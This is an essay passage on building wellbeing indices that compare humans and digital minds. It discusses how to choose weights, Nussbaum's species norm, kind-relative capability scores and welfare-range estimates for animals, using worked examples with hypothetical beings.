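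The index is less stable when used to identify who is poor. Alkire and Nogales Carvajal (2019), in *Sensitivity Analyses in Poverty Measurement*, tried 231 weightings and considered 21 plausible because they gave each dimension between 25 and 50 per cent of the weight. For each weighting, they divided the number of people who were poor under both that weighting and the usual one by the number who were poor under at least one of the two. The result was above 0.65 for most countries under plausible weights. In about a tenth of cases, though, it was 0.55 or lower, so at least 45 per cent of the people who were poor under either weighting were poor under only one. This could happen even when the overall poverty rate hardly changed. The choice of weights therefore matters more when a government uses an index to decide which families get a grant than when it uses one to compare regions.

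They also found that removing a single living-standard indicator often changed who counted as poor by as much as very unequal weights did. Critics of the MPI have mostly argued about its weights, but the choice of indicators may deserve as much attention.

These results don't suggest that an index for humans and digital minds would be equally stable. Country rankings stay much the same when the weights change, partly because deprivations tend to occur together. Alkire and colleagues found that, depending on the deprivation, between 81 and 99 per cent of people who had it also had at least one other. In the example, nobody has both nourishment and control over copies, so shifting weight between them always improves the result for one kind of mind and worsens it for the other.

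### Where weights come from

If missing functionings score zero and each dimension has a weight of 0.25, Dex scores 5.5 and Ana 4.75. If nourishment has a weight of 0.4 and the other dimensions 0.2 each, Ana scores 5.4 and Dex 4.4. When the other three weights are equal, Ana ranks above Dex if nourishment's weight exceeds 11/35, or about 0.31. Ranking them this way therefore requires a reason for setting nourishment's weight above or below that value.

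In *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Wellbeing*, Decancq and Lugo (2013) sort the methods for choosing weights into three classes. *Data-driven* methods use only facts about who has what, *normative* methods use only judgements about what matters, and *hybrid* methods use both.

One data-driven method gives more weight to a functioning if more beings have it. In a population of 80 humans and 20 digital minds, suppose everyone has affiliation and learning, only the humans have nourishment, and only the digital minds have control over copies. Weights proportional to these numbers put Ana just ahead of Dex, by 5.80 to 5.73. If each digital mind made one copy of itself, Dex would lead by 6.0 to 5.4, although neither life had changed. Other data-driven methods derive weights from the correlations between dimensions, or give each being the weights most favorable to it. One objection to all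 of them is that how common a functioning is, or how closely it correlates with another, doesn't determine how much it is worth.

Equal weights are the most common normative choice, and UNDP uses them for the three dimensions of both its indices. How much each item counts still depends on how the evaluator groups them. In the MPI, an undernourished child counts three times as much as a lack of electricity because health has two indicators and the standard of living has six. In the example, an evaluator could divide the dimensions into bodily functionings (N) and mental ones (A, L and M) and give each group half the weight. Ana would then lead by 5.8 to 3.7. If the evaluator instead combined N and M under "maintaining oneself" and gave each of the three resulting groups a third of the weight, Dex would lead by 6.3 to 5.0.

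Experts could choose the weights instead, but no expert has experienced both nourishment and control over copies. The weights could also come from market prices, but the prices of food and secure data storage depend on supply from farms and data centres as well as on how much each matters to the being that buys it.

Hybrid methods ask people which trade-offs they would accept, or use surveys to find which functionings correlate with life satisfaction. Either approach can produce weights for humans, and perhaps separate weights for digital minds, but combining the two sets would require a unit that means the same in both kinds of life.

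### Public reasoning

Sen accepted that a particular evaluation may need weights, but didn't want them to be permanent. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), which *Normative Choices in Measurement Design* quotes, he called the search for predetermined weights "conceptually ungrounded". People may change their minds about what matters after hearing other people's reasons, and a fixed formula can't allow for that. He thought it absurd to claim that the capability approach is usable only if it comes with a set of weights.

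Weights can also depend on what an index is for. *Normative Choices in Measurement Design* describes a region with good schools and rutted roads. An index of long-term poverty might give education more weight because it matters more in people's lives, while an index for next year's budget might give roads more weight because they need more work. To compare one year with another, a government can fix the weights for a period such as a decade and then review them.

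Public discussion doesn't require a vote on every weight. In *Disadvantage* (2007), the philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit argued for a democratic procedure, but warned that people's valuations may be distorted, or limited by what they have experienced. They would add other evidence and look for rankings that hold under a range of plausible weights. Humans and digital minds will normally have limited experience of what matters to each other. Ana can explain to Dex what hunger is like, and Dex can explain what it is like to know that someone else could delete it. Each might learn enough to reject some weights as unreasonable, but neither could check the other's account against their own memories.

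### Declining to choose weights

An evaluator could publish each dimension separately. Alkire, Foster and colleagues call this a dashboard in *Multidimensional Poverty Measurement and Analysis*. It keeps all the information and avoids a total that people could dispute, but it doesn't show whether poverty as a whole has gone up or down. For Wolff and de-Shalit, an index of disadvantage "seems inescapable" because anyone who has to divide a budget needs an overall assessment.

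One argument for choosing weights deliberately is that a budget favours someone even when nobody has discussed weights. Suppose the same money could raise Ben's nourishment by 2 or Eli's control over its copies by 3. Officials might pay for the food out of habit, and Eli would lose just as much as if they had compared the two. If they aim to do the most good, their choice makes sense only if a unit of nourishment is worth at least one and a half times a unit of control.

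Leaving a dimension out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. An index designed for humans would probably not include control over copies. If someone later applied it to digital minds, with equal weights on N, A and L, Ana would lead Dex by 19 to 16. Adding M would put Dex back in front.

The argument doesn't prove that every decision needs exact weights, since a range is sometimes enough. Officials who toss a coin between Ben and Eli also aren't committed to any exchange rate, because they needn't claim that the one they help gains more. The reason to state weights is that other people can then criticise them. Alkire, Foster and colleagues observe that composite indices have prompted experts, politicians and the public to debate their trade-offs. Ravallion could calculate the value of a year of life in Zimbabwe only because UNDP had published its formula.

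### Who should set the weights?

An official who chooses weights for a human poverty index has at least some idea of what going hungry would be like, and might one day be poor. Humans and Dex will never be in each other's position, so this check on self-interest is missing.

If humans set the weights alone, they might overrate the capabilities they know. With 0.4 on nourishment and 0.2 on each other capability, Ana leads Dex by 5.4 to 4.4. If digital minds gave the 0.4 to control over copies instead, Dex would lead by 5.6 to 3.8. Many of the people who make rules for farm animals already have a conflict of interest, because they eat the animals.

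However, a high weight on nourishment doesn't always benefit humans. A fund that aims to do the most good would count a unit of nourishment for Ana as worth twice a unit of control for Dex, so it would feed Ana. A fund that helps whoever is worse off would count Ana as better off under the same weights, so it would help Dex. To win money from the second fund, humans would have to play down what they have and stress the control over copies that they lack. Requiring both funds to use the same weights would make it harder for either kind of mind to rig the index. This requirement would help less if nearly all the money went through one type of fund.

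Humans also have a practical case for choosing the weights alone at first. Nobody yet knows how well a digital mind's statements would reflect its interests, and humans can hold one another responsible for bad decisions. They could appoint advocates for digital minds and publish a second ranking with the weights the advocates propose.

If digital minds vote too, and the index averages the weights that voters want, digital minds can again shift the average by copying themselves. With the weights above, Ana leads Dex by 4.87 to 4.80 when two humans and one digital mind vote. If the digital mind makes one copy of itself and the copy votes the same way, Dex leads by 5.0 to 4.6.

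Numbers arguably ought to matter. If a policy affects a million digital minds and a thousand humans, it would be strange to ignore the difference. The objection is to creating voters in order to win. A rule could prevent this by counting only minds that existed before anyone proposed the vote, but if reviews came every ten years, there would still be a reason to make copies in the ninth year. Giving each kind of mind half the votes would remove that reason, though Dex and Eli might differ enough to claim that they are two kinds.

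Digital minds may also get their values from their makers. A company that sells data storage could build minds that care intensely about control over their stored state, then cite their votes to argue for public spending on storage. But parents, schools and advertisers shape human values too, and nobody takes away people's votes for that reason. It would be fairer to ask whether a mind's values are well-informed and well-considered, the test that Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert apply to preferences. However, a maker might design a mind to pass this test.

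An evaluator might count votes as evidence about what is valuable, or to give each being a say in decisions that affect it. A thousand minds with the same built-in preference provide little more evidence than one, but if the purpose is to give each being a say, all thousand have a claim. The evaluator could therefore discount their agreement when estimating what control over copies is worth, and still let each of them object to a decision.

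An impartial procedure for choosing weights would not entirely avoid these disputes. Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Someone behind such a veil who might turn out to be either Ana or Dex would have to judge how bad it is to be a hungry human compared with a digital mind that others can delete, which is the comparison the weights were supposed to provide. Other procedures also depend on assumptions, though weaker ones. For example, the two kinds could draw lots to decide whose weights to use, but they would first have to agree on who takes part and whether each kind or each individual gets an equal chance.

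The best reply is that the parties can start from much less than a full index. They might agree only that each of them has interests, and that being starved or deleted against one's will is very bad. That is enough to begin negotiating weights, which they could revise as they learn more about one another. Weights chosen this way would have the standing of a treaty, in that Ana and Dex could both accept them as fair terms for dividing a budget even if each still thought the index was wrong about which of them was better off.

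## Scores relative to what each kind of mind can do

An evaluator could judge how well Ana is doing for a human and how well Dex is doing for a digital mind, and then compare the two results. Ana and Dex would then not have to negotiate how much weight to give nourishment relative to control over copies. People already think about animals this way. Many dog owners can say whether a dog has a good life for a dog, but not whether its life is better than a cow's.

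### Nussbaum's species norm

Nussbaum has built a theory of justice on this idea. Her 2006 book *Frontiers of Justice* extends justice to three groups that Rawls's theory does not adequately cover. Davidson's *Justice for All?* lists them as people with disabilities, people in other countries and nonhuman animals. Nussbaum developed the part on animals further in *Justice for Animals* (2023).

In the New Republic interview *Martha Nussbaum's Case for Animal Rights*, Nussbaum describes a separate list of central capabilities for each type of animal. In her view, an animal receives minimal justice if it is above a reasonable threshold for the capabilities on its kind's list. The general headings, such as health, play and affiliation, apply to both humans and other animals, but the details differ. An elephant, for example, needs a herd led by a female to have a social life.

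The *species norm* is the standard for judging whether a creature has decent opportunities for its kind. *Martha Nussbaum*, a set of lecture notes, illustrates it with the example of language. Suppose a chimpanzee and a person with a severe cognitive disability could each learn the same few words. The words would be an optional extra for the chimpanzee, because chimpanzees flourish in their own communities without human language, but some access to language is essential to a dignified life for the person. The norm therefore gives a reason to record a low score for a person who cannot speak and a dash for a chimpanzee.

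To set a norm for a species, someone has to decide which of its characteristic abilities contribute to a flourishing life and which are harmful. Crooked Timber's *Nussbaum on the Animals* (2006) reports that Nussbaum denies we can "simply read off norms from the way nature actually is". According to OpenGlobalRights' *Justice for Animals*, she looks to an animal's "significant strivings", which tend to depend on its species. A digital mind may have strivings too, but its designer may have chosen them.

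### Thresholds without weights

Assume further that the human thresholds are N6, A4 and L4, and the digital ones are A5, L5 and M3. Ana and Dex are above all of their thresholds. Ben, at N5, is below the one for nourishment, and Eli is below all three of its thresholds. As with Gotoh and Yoshihara's group minimums, an evaluator can apply these thresholds without weighing nourishment against control over copies.

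As with those minimums, we can't use thresholds to rank Ana against Dex or to decide whether to help Ben or Eli first. Eli has more shortfalls, but counting them would treat them all as equally serious.

The choice of thresholds can also favour one kind of mind. If the digital thresholds were A3, L4 and M2, Eli would have no claim. In *The Moral Status of Animals*, Nussbaum (2018) warns that people's sympathy for animals is easily corrupted by their interest in a comfortable life that depends on using them. People who profit from digital minds would have a similar motive to set low thresholds.

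Someone must also decide which beings get thresholds. *Justice for Animals* covers only sentient creatures, those that can feel. *Animal sentience and the capabilities approach to justice*, an essay review of the book, points out that we don't know how many sentient creatures there are or how strong their claims are relative to one another. These questions are at least as uncertain for digital minds.

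### Shares of a maximum

To rank everyone, an evaluator could divide each of a being's levels by the highest level its kind can reach, then average the results to get the being's *kind-relative score*. Suppose humans can reach at most N10, A8 and L8, and digital minds at most A20, L30 and M12. The resulting scores depend on these assumed maximums.

| | N | A | L | M | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
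| Ana | 8/10 = 0.800 | 6/8 = 0.750 | 5/8 = 0.625 | – | 0.725 |
| Ben | 5/10 = 0.500 | 4/8 = 0.500 | 5/8 = 0.625 | – | 0.542 |
| Dex | – | 7/20 = 0.350 | 9/30 = 0.300 | 6/12 = 0.500 | 0.383 |
| Eli | – | 3/20 = 0.150 | 4/30 = 0.133 | 2/12 = 0.167 | 0.150 |

Dex scored 22, Ana 19 and Ben 14 when every dimension had equal weight and missing functionings scored zero. Both humans rank above Dex when scores are relative to what each kind of mind can do.

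The new score has the advantage of not requiring a number for a missing functioning. It also doesn't depend on units, provided that zero on each dimension means having none of it. If we measure nourishment in units half the size, Ana has 16 out of a possible 20, which is still 0.8. Ana ranks above Dex whatever weights we use within each kind, because her lowest share is 0.625 and Dex's highest is 0.5.

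But the maxima now determine how much each unit counts, as the weights did before. One more unit of learning adds an eighth to a human's share and a thirtieth to a digital mind's, so it counts 3.75 times as much for Ana as for Dex. The score can also rank Ana above Dex even though Dex dominates on the shared dimensions, with more affiliation and more learning.

If engineers discovered that digital minds can reach L60, Dex's share of learning would fall from 0.30 to 0.15, and its average from 0.383 to 0.333. If all three digital maxima doubled, its average would be 0.192. Dex would still have the same friends, knowledge and control over its copies.

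The fall would be especially strange if Dex itself could now reach L60. Its capability set would have gained options and lost none, so by the inclusion rule Dex would have more freedom than before.

Dex might be worse off if other digital minds could reach L60 and Dex could not. They might begin to work and talk in ways that Dex couldn't follow, much as a person who cannot read is at a disadvantage where everyone else can. But if nobody had yet gone beyond L9, the higher limit wouldn't harm Dex. The kind-relative score falls by the same amount in both cases. An evaluator who uses a threshold can distinguish them by raising it when digital minds come to need more learning to take part in their communities, and leaving it unchanged otherwise.

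### Minds that can be copied or redesigned

The maxima depend on a being's kind. For animals, Rethink Priorities' *Comparisons of capacity for welfare and moral status across species* limits capacity to the normal variation among typical members of a species. Its example is a pig that will spend her whole life in a crate. She would have almost no capacity for a good life if we considered only what could happen to her there, but if we considered every imaginable change, we would have to include a world where a god gave her the mind of a superintelligent machine.

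The report also excludes a pig genetically engineered to feel extraordinary pleasure, because we can learn nothing about ordinary pigs from it. The report uses Vallentyne's distinction between capacity and potential. Most adults have the potential to play a simple piano piece after practice, but few have the capacity to play one now.

Digital minds have no natural variation to serve as a standard, because somebody engineered all of them. Suppose Dex's present hardware limits it to A10, L10 and M8. Its average share is 0.783 when measured against those limits, which ranks it above Ana, but 0.383 when measured against everything a digital mind can reach, which ranks it below her. The higher levels look like mere potential if an upgrade takes years and depends on someone else's permission, but more like options Dex already has if it can order one and install it in an afternoon.

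If the norm were instead the average level of a kind, a mind below the average could raise its score by copying itself. Dex and Eli have an average affiliation of 5, and Eli has 60 per cent of that. If Eli copied itself until there were 99 Elis and one Dex, the average would fall to 3.04, and each Eli would have about 99 per cent of it, even though Eli's affiliation had not changed.

A designer could also build a new kind of mind that can't go beyond A3, L4 and M2. A mind of that kind with exactly Eli's levels would have a perfect score of 1 and rank above Ana. An evaluator who objects that this mind is just a limited version of Eli needs an account of kinds that doesn't depend on what their members can do.

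### Višak's equality view

Equal shares are equally good only if a full share is worth the same to every kind of being. Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it, and Višak (2022) defends a similar claim about it in *Capacity for Welfare across Species*, arguing that all beings with welfare have the same capacity for it despite their different mental abilities. On this *equality view*, a completely contented mouse can be as well off as a completely contented human.

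The opposing *difference view* holds that some beings have a greater capacity for welfare because of their mental abilities. The philosopher Shelly Kagan defends it by listing goods that other animals lack or have in lesser forms, such as relationships based on mutual understanding, scientific knowledge and the appreciation of art. Višak grants that these goods matter in most human lives, but doubts that lacking them gives an animal less capacity for welfare. For instance, it isn't clear why having no friends should make a naturally solitary animal worse off than a social one.

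She illustrates her view with work by the animal welfare scientist Mark Bracke, who scored animals from 1 to 4 on how well their living conditions met each of their needs. Hens in battery cages got 4 for food and water, but 2 for rest, because they had a wire floor and no perch. The hens averaged 2.16 across all the needs he included, and dairy cows at pasture averaged 3.19. The cows didn't lose points for having no perch, because cows don't need one.

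Višak gives three arguments for the equality view. Fischer and Timmerman (2024), in *Capacity for Welfare across Species*, a review with the same title as her book, reject each of them:

- *Welfare science*: Višak argues that welfare scientists talk about welfare as a share of what an animal can achieve. Fischer and Timmerman reply that these scientists want to improve the care of particular species, so the way they talk is little guide to how species compare.
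- *Theories of welfare*: She also argues that the most plausible theories that don't equate welfare with pleasure treat it as relative, for example as the extent to which a being gets what it prefers. They reply that how many preferences a being has satisfied, and how strong they are, could matter too.
- *Evolution*: Pleasure helps an animal choose what is useful for its survival. Višak therefore thinks it would make no sense for one species to feel only mild pleasures and pains while another feels extreme ones. They answer that evolution doesn't make abilities equally useful to every species. An owl has extraordinary vision, while a naked mole rat can barely tell light from dark.

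The evolutionary argument is even weaker for digital minds, because a designer could give one mind intense pleasures and another faint ones, whether or not this helped them survive.

Fischer and Timmerman's main objection concerns a woman they call Elderly Eileen. She has many strong and complex preferences, all satisfied except a very mild wish that the Phoenix Suns would win the basketball championship. A pill would replace that wish with an equally mild wish for the Suns to lose, and would permanently erase all her other preferences. If welfare is the share of her preferences satisfied, Eileen should take the pill, because her share would rise to 100 per cent. That seems absurd, since she would lose nearly everything she cares about.

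A software update could do the same to Dex. If it reduced Dex's levels and maxima to 1 on all three dimensions, Dex's average share would rise from 0.383 to 1. An evaluator could avoid this by keeping the maxima from before the update, in which case Dex's share would fall to 0.056. This wouldn't help with a mind built with low maxima, because it would have no earlier maxima to use.

The equality view also leaves open how to compare lives of different lengths. Višak (2023) acknowledges that the view can be seen as relativising, and that its supporters may therefore be drawn to measuring welfare relative to a species' natural lifespan. But according to another review of the book, Faria's *Capacity for Welfare Across Species* (2024), Višak holds that a longer life gives a being more capacity for welfare. On that view, cats that are as happy as humans at every moment are worse off over their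 whole lives because their lives are shorter. If we treat Ana's and Dex's shares as welfare and Ana lives for 80 years, Dex would have more total welfare than her after about 151 years.

Faria asks whether people who give priority to the worst off should then move resources from humans to cats. Višak isn't worried about this, because nothing can make cats live much longer. Faria points out that the question would arise again if technology could greatly increase an animal's capacity for welfare. Such enhancement might be routine for digital minds.

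### From shares to a common scale

If Kagan is right, an evaluator has to convert the shares before comparing them across kinds. The evaluator could do this using each being's *welfare range*, the distance between the best and worst states it can be in. Suppose −1 is the worst welfare any being could have and 1 is the best. An elephant's welfare might run from −0.9 to 0.9, and an ant's from −0.009 to 0.009.

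If the elephant is 10 per cent as badly off as it could be, its welfare is 10 per cent of −0.9, or −0.09. If the ant is 50 per cent as badly off as it could be, its welfare is −0.0045. The ant is doing much worse for an ant, but the elephant's welfare is twenty times as far below zero.

We can try the same conversion on the four minds if we assume that a share of capability is also a share of the good half of a being's welfare range. Let the digital range be *r* times the human one. Ana then scores 0.725 and Dex 0.383*r*, so Dex ranks above Ana if *r* is greater than about 1.9. If *r* is 5, even Eli ranks above Ana, by 0.75 to 0.725. Under the equality view, *r* is 1, and both humans rank above both digital minds.

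### Rethink Priorities' estimates for animals

Some practical decisions require estimates of these ranges. *A theoretical approach to improving interspecies welfare comparisons* gives the example of whether docking tails is worse for pigs than trimming beaks is for chickens.

Rethink Priorities scored species on measurable traits to estimate welfare ranges for eleven farmed species, with the human range set at 1. It assumed that welfare consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experiences, and that equal amounts of welfare matter equally whoever has them. Nobody can measure the intensity of a pleasure directly, so the researchers began with theories about what pleasure and pain do, which may include helping animals to represent what is good or bad for them, compare options, or learn. They then searched the scientific literature for more than 100 traits linked to such functions. One was reversal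 learning, the ability to stop doing something that used to bring a reward and switch to something else.

The project's researchers built several models to combine the evidence, but left some out of the final estimates. They excluded an "Equality Model" because critics could accuse it of favouring animals, a quantitative model because too much data was missing, and two others because they relied on assumptions beyond the project's own. They ran the remaining models many times with randomly varied inputs to see how much the results could vary.

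They also adjusted for the possibility that some animals have more experiences per second than humans do, and for doubt about whether an animal is sentient at all. According to the project's technical document, *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, the average estimated probability of sentience was 0.925 for pigs and 0.466 for bees.

| Species | Median estimate | Spread (5th to 95th percentile) |
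|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Crayfish | 0.038 | 0 to 0.491 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Crabs | 0.023 | 0 to 0.414 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

The chicken's median is an estimate of how intense a chicken's best and worst experiences are compared with a human's, after the adjustments. It doesn't account for how long either lives, and it doesn't mean that three chickens are worth one human.

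Rethink Priorities uses a simpler figure to show how a charity could apply such a range. It supposes that a chicken's range is 10 per cent of a human's, and that a chicken is 50 per cent as badly off as it could be in a conventional cage and 25 per cent in a cage-free system. Moving the chicken to the cage-free system then improves its welfare by 25 per cent of the bad half of its range. If the good and bad halves are equal for both species, that is worth 2.5 per cent of the good half of a human's range. On these assumptions, moving forty chickens for a year does as much good as giving one person an extra year in full health.

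The estimates are very uncertain. The 95th percentile for pigs is about 200 times the 5th, and the researchers call all their figures placeholders. They record most traits only as present or absent, though traits can vary in degree. They find it implausible that bees have a higher median than salmon, but left the result because they had no principled way to correct it. They also have no independent way to check any of the estimates.

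### Browning's similarity assumptions

In *Welfare comparisons within and across species* (2023), the philosopher Heather Browning explains why such estimates are hard to check, using the example of two otters she worked with, Paddy and Sneezy. If each gets some yabbies, a kind of crayfish, Paddy's combined response, including her calls and heart rate, might score 200 and Sneezy's 100. Paddy may be enjoying the food more, or Sneezy may enjoy it just as much and show it less. The measurements fit both explanations.

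One solution is to assume that the otters have a similar capacity for welfare. Across different conditions, Paddy's responses range from 15 to 350 and Sneezy's from 2 to 180. If the ends of both ranges represent the same feelings, the otters are enjoying the yabbies about equally, because both their responses are about 55 per cent of the way up their ranges. If we instead assume that the same response always reflects the same feeling, Paddy is enjoying hers twice as much as Sneezy.

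Similar brains and a shared evolutionary history can support either assumption. Agreement between several measures can also help, if different mechanisms produce them. If Paddy reacts more strongly on all of them, she probably feels more, but if she does so only on some, the otters probably differ in how they show their feelings. This evidence is strongest for members of the same species. Browning doubts that either assumption would hold between a lion and a lungfish.

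When neither assumption is justified, she suggests making the decision without comparing welfare. A zoo could count bringing a lungfish to its best possible state as equally important as doing the same for a lion, even if the lion would feel three times as much. She admits that weights set by convention may be arbitrary. The zoo could also look for changes that help some animals and harm none, which only requires comparing each animal with itself. But this doesn't help a zoo that has to choose between buying a heated rock for the lion and new logs for the lungfish.

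### Comparing biological and digital welfare

Lions and lungfish at least share distant ancestors and have brains made of similar cells. A digital mind's feelings might differ from an animal's in origin, structure and function, so a trait that indicates strong feelings in animals might not indicate them in a computer. Pain might even be one type of state in all animals and its digital counterpart another, with no common scale of intensity. Some philosophers think that each form of life sets its own standard, so we can compare two elephants but not an elephant and an ant.

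People once doubted that anyone could compare the welfare of two humans, and later had similar doubts about different species. In both cases researchers found methods that are good enough for some purposes, which is one reason for optimism. But those methods relied on similar bodies or shared ancestry, so their success is weak evidence that other methods will work for digital minds.

Rough comparisons are a better reason for optimism. Someone who can rescue either an elephant or an ant from a burning house, but not both, doesn't need exact welfare ranges. A policy that benefits both humans and digital minds doesn't require anyone to compare the size of the benefits.

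Digital minds might also be able to describe their experiences, which ants can't. These reports would be useful only if we had reason to trust them, since a designer could train a digital mind to say it was content. If researchers learned to check them against what was happening inside the system, it could become easier to compare humans with digital minds than with insects.

In November 2024, Rethink Priorities published a research agenda on digital welfare, and its team was modelling the probability that existing AI systems were conscious. Such probabilities could be used like the sentience adjustment for animals, but estimating a system's welfare range would also require evidence about how intense its experiences could be.

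*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts on how much welfare digital minds might be capable of. The survey covered only minds with at least roughly the welfare capacity of a typical human. The median forecasts suggested that if someone creates the first such mind by 2040, digital minds would together have as much capacity as a billion humans five years later. Most participants doubted that minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity would contribute much of the total within ten years. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important.

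The number of digital minds matters as well. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) estimates how many AI systems with traits such as agency, personality and intelligence may exist in the coming decades. He uses two approaches: one predicts how widely people will adopt these systems for different uses, and the other starts from trends in computer chips. A population estimate could help a government plan, but it doesn't show whether an individual like Dex is better off than Ana.

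### What carries over to capabilities

All of these estimates concern welfare, not capability. A welfare range describes how good or bad a being's life can be, and the estimates for animals measure only pleasure and pain. They therefore can't show how much Dex's learning is worth compared with Ana's nourishment, or what either gains from having options they don't take. A mind designed to be blissful could have high welfare and almost no freedom.

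Many functionings are easier to observe than feelings. A doctor can check whether Ana is well nourished, and an engineer whether Dex can delete its own copies. But combining such facts into one score requires weights. Browning raises the same difficulty for theories that identify animal welfare with physical health. Anyone applying such a theory would have to decide whether a lion with a kidney infection is worse off than a lungfish with an injured fin.

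Browning's two assumptions have counterparts for capabilities. The kind-relative score treats reaching the maximum as equally valuable for every kind of mind, much like assuming that both otters have the same capacity for welfare. Adding up raw levels treats one unit of learning as equally valuable in every life, much like assuming that the same response always reflects the same feeling. Ana ranks above Dex under the first method and below Dex under the second. The otters' similar brains might be a reason to prefer one assumption, but Ana and Dex have no shared biology that could provide such a reason.

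Choosing between these methods isn't always necessary. If missing functionings count as zero in the raw totals, Eli comes last under both methods, with a raw total of 9 against Ben's 14 and a relative score of 0.150 against Dex's 0.383. A fund that wanted to help the worst off of the four could therefore choose Eli under either method.
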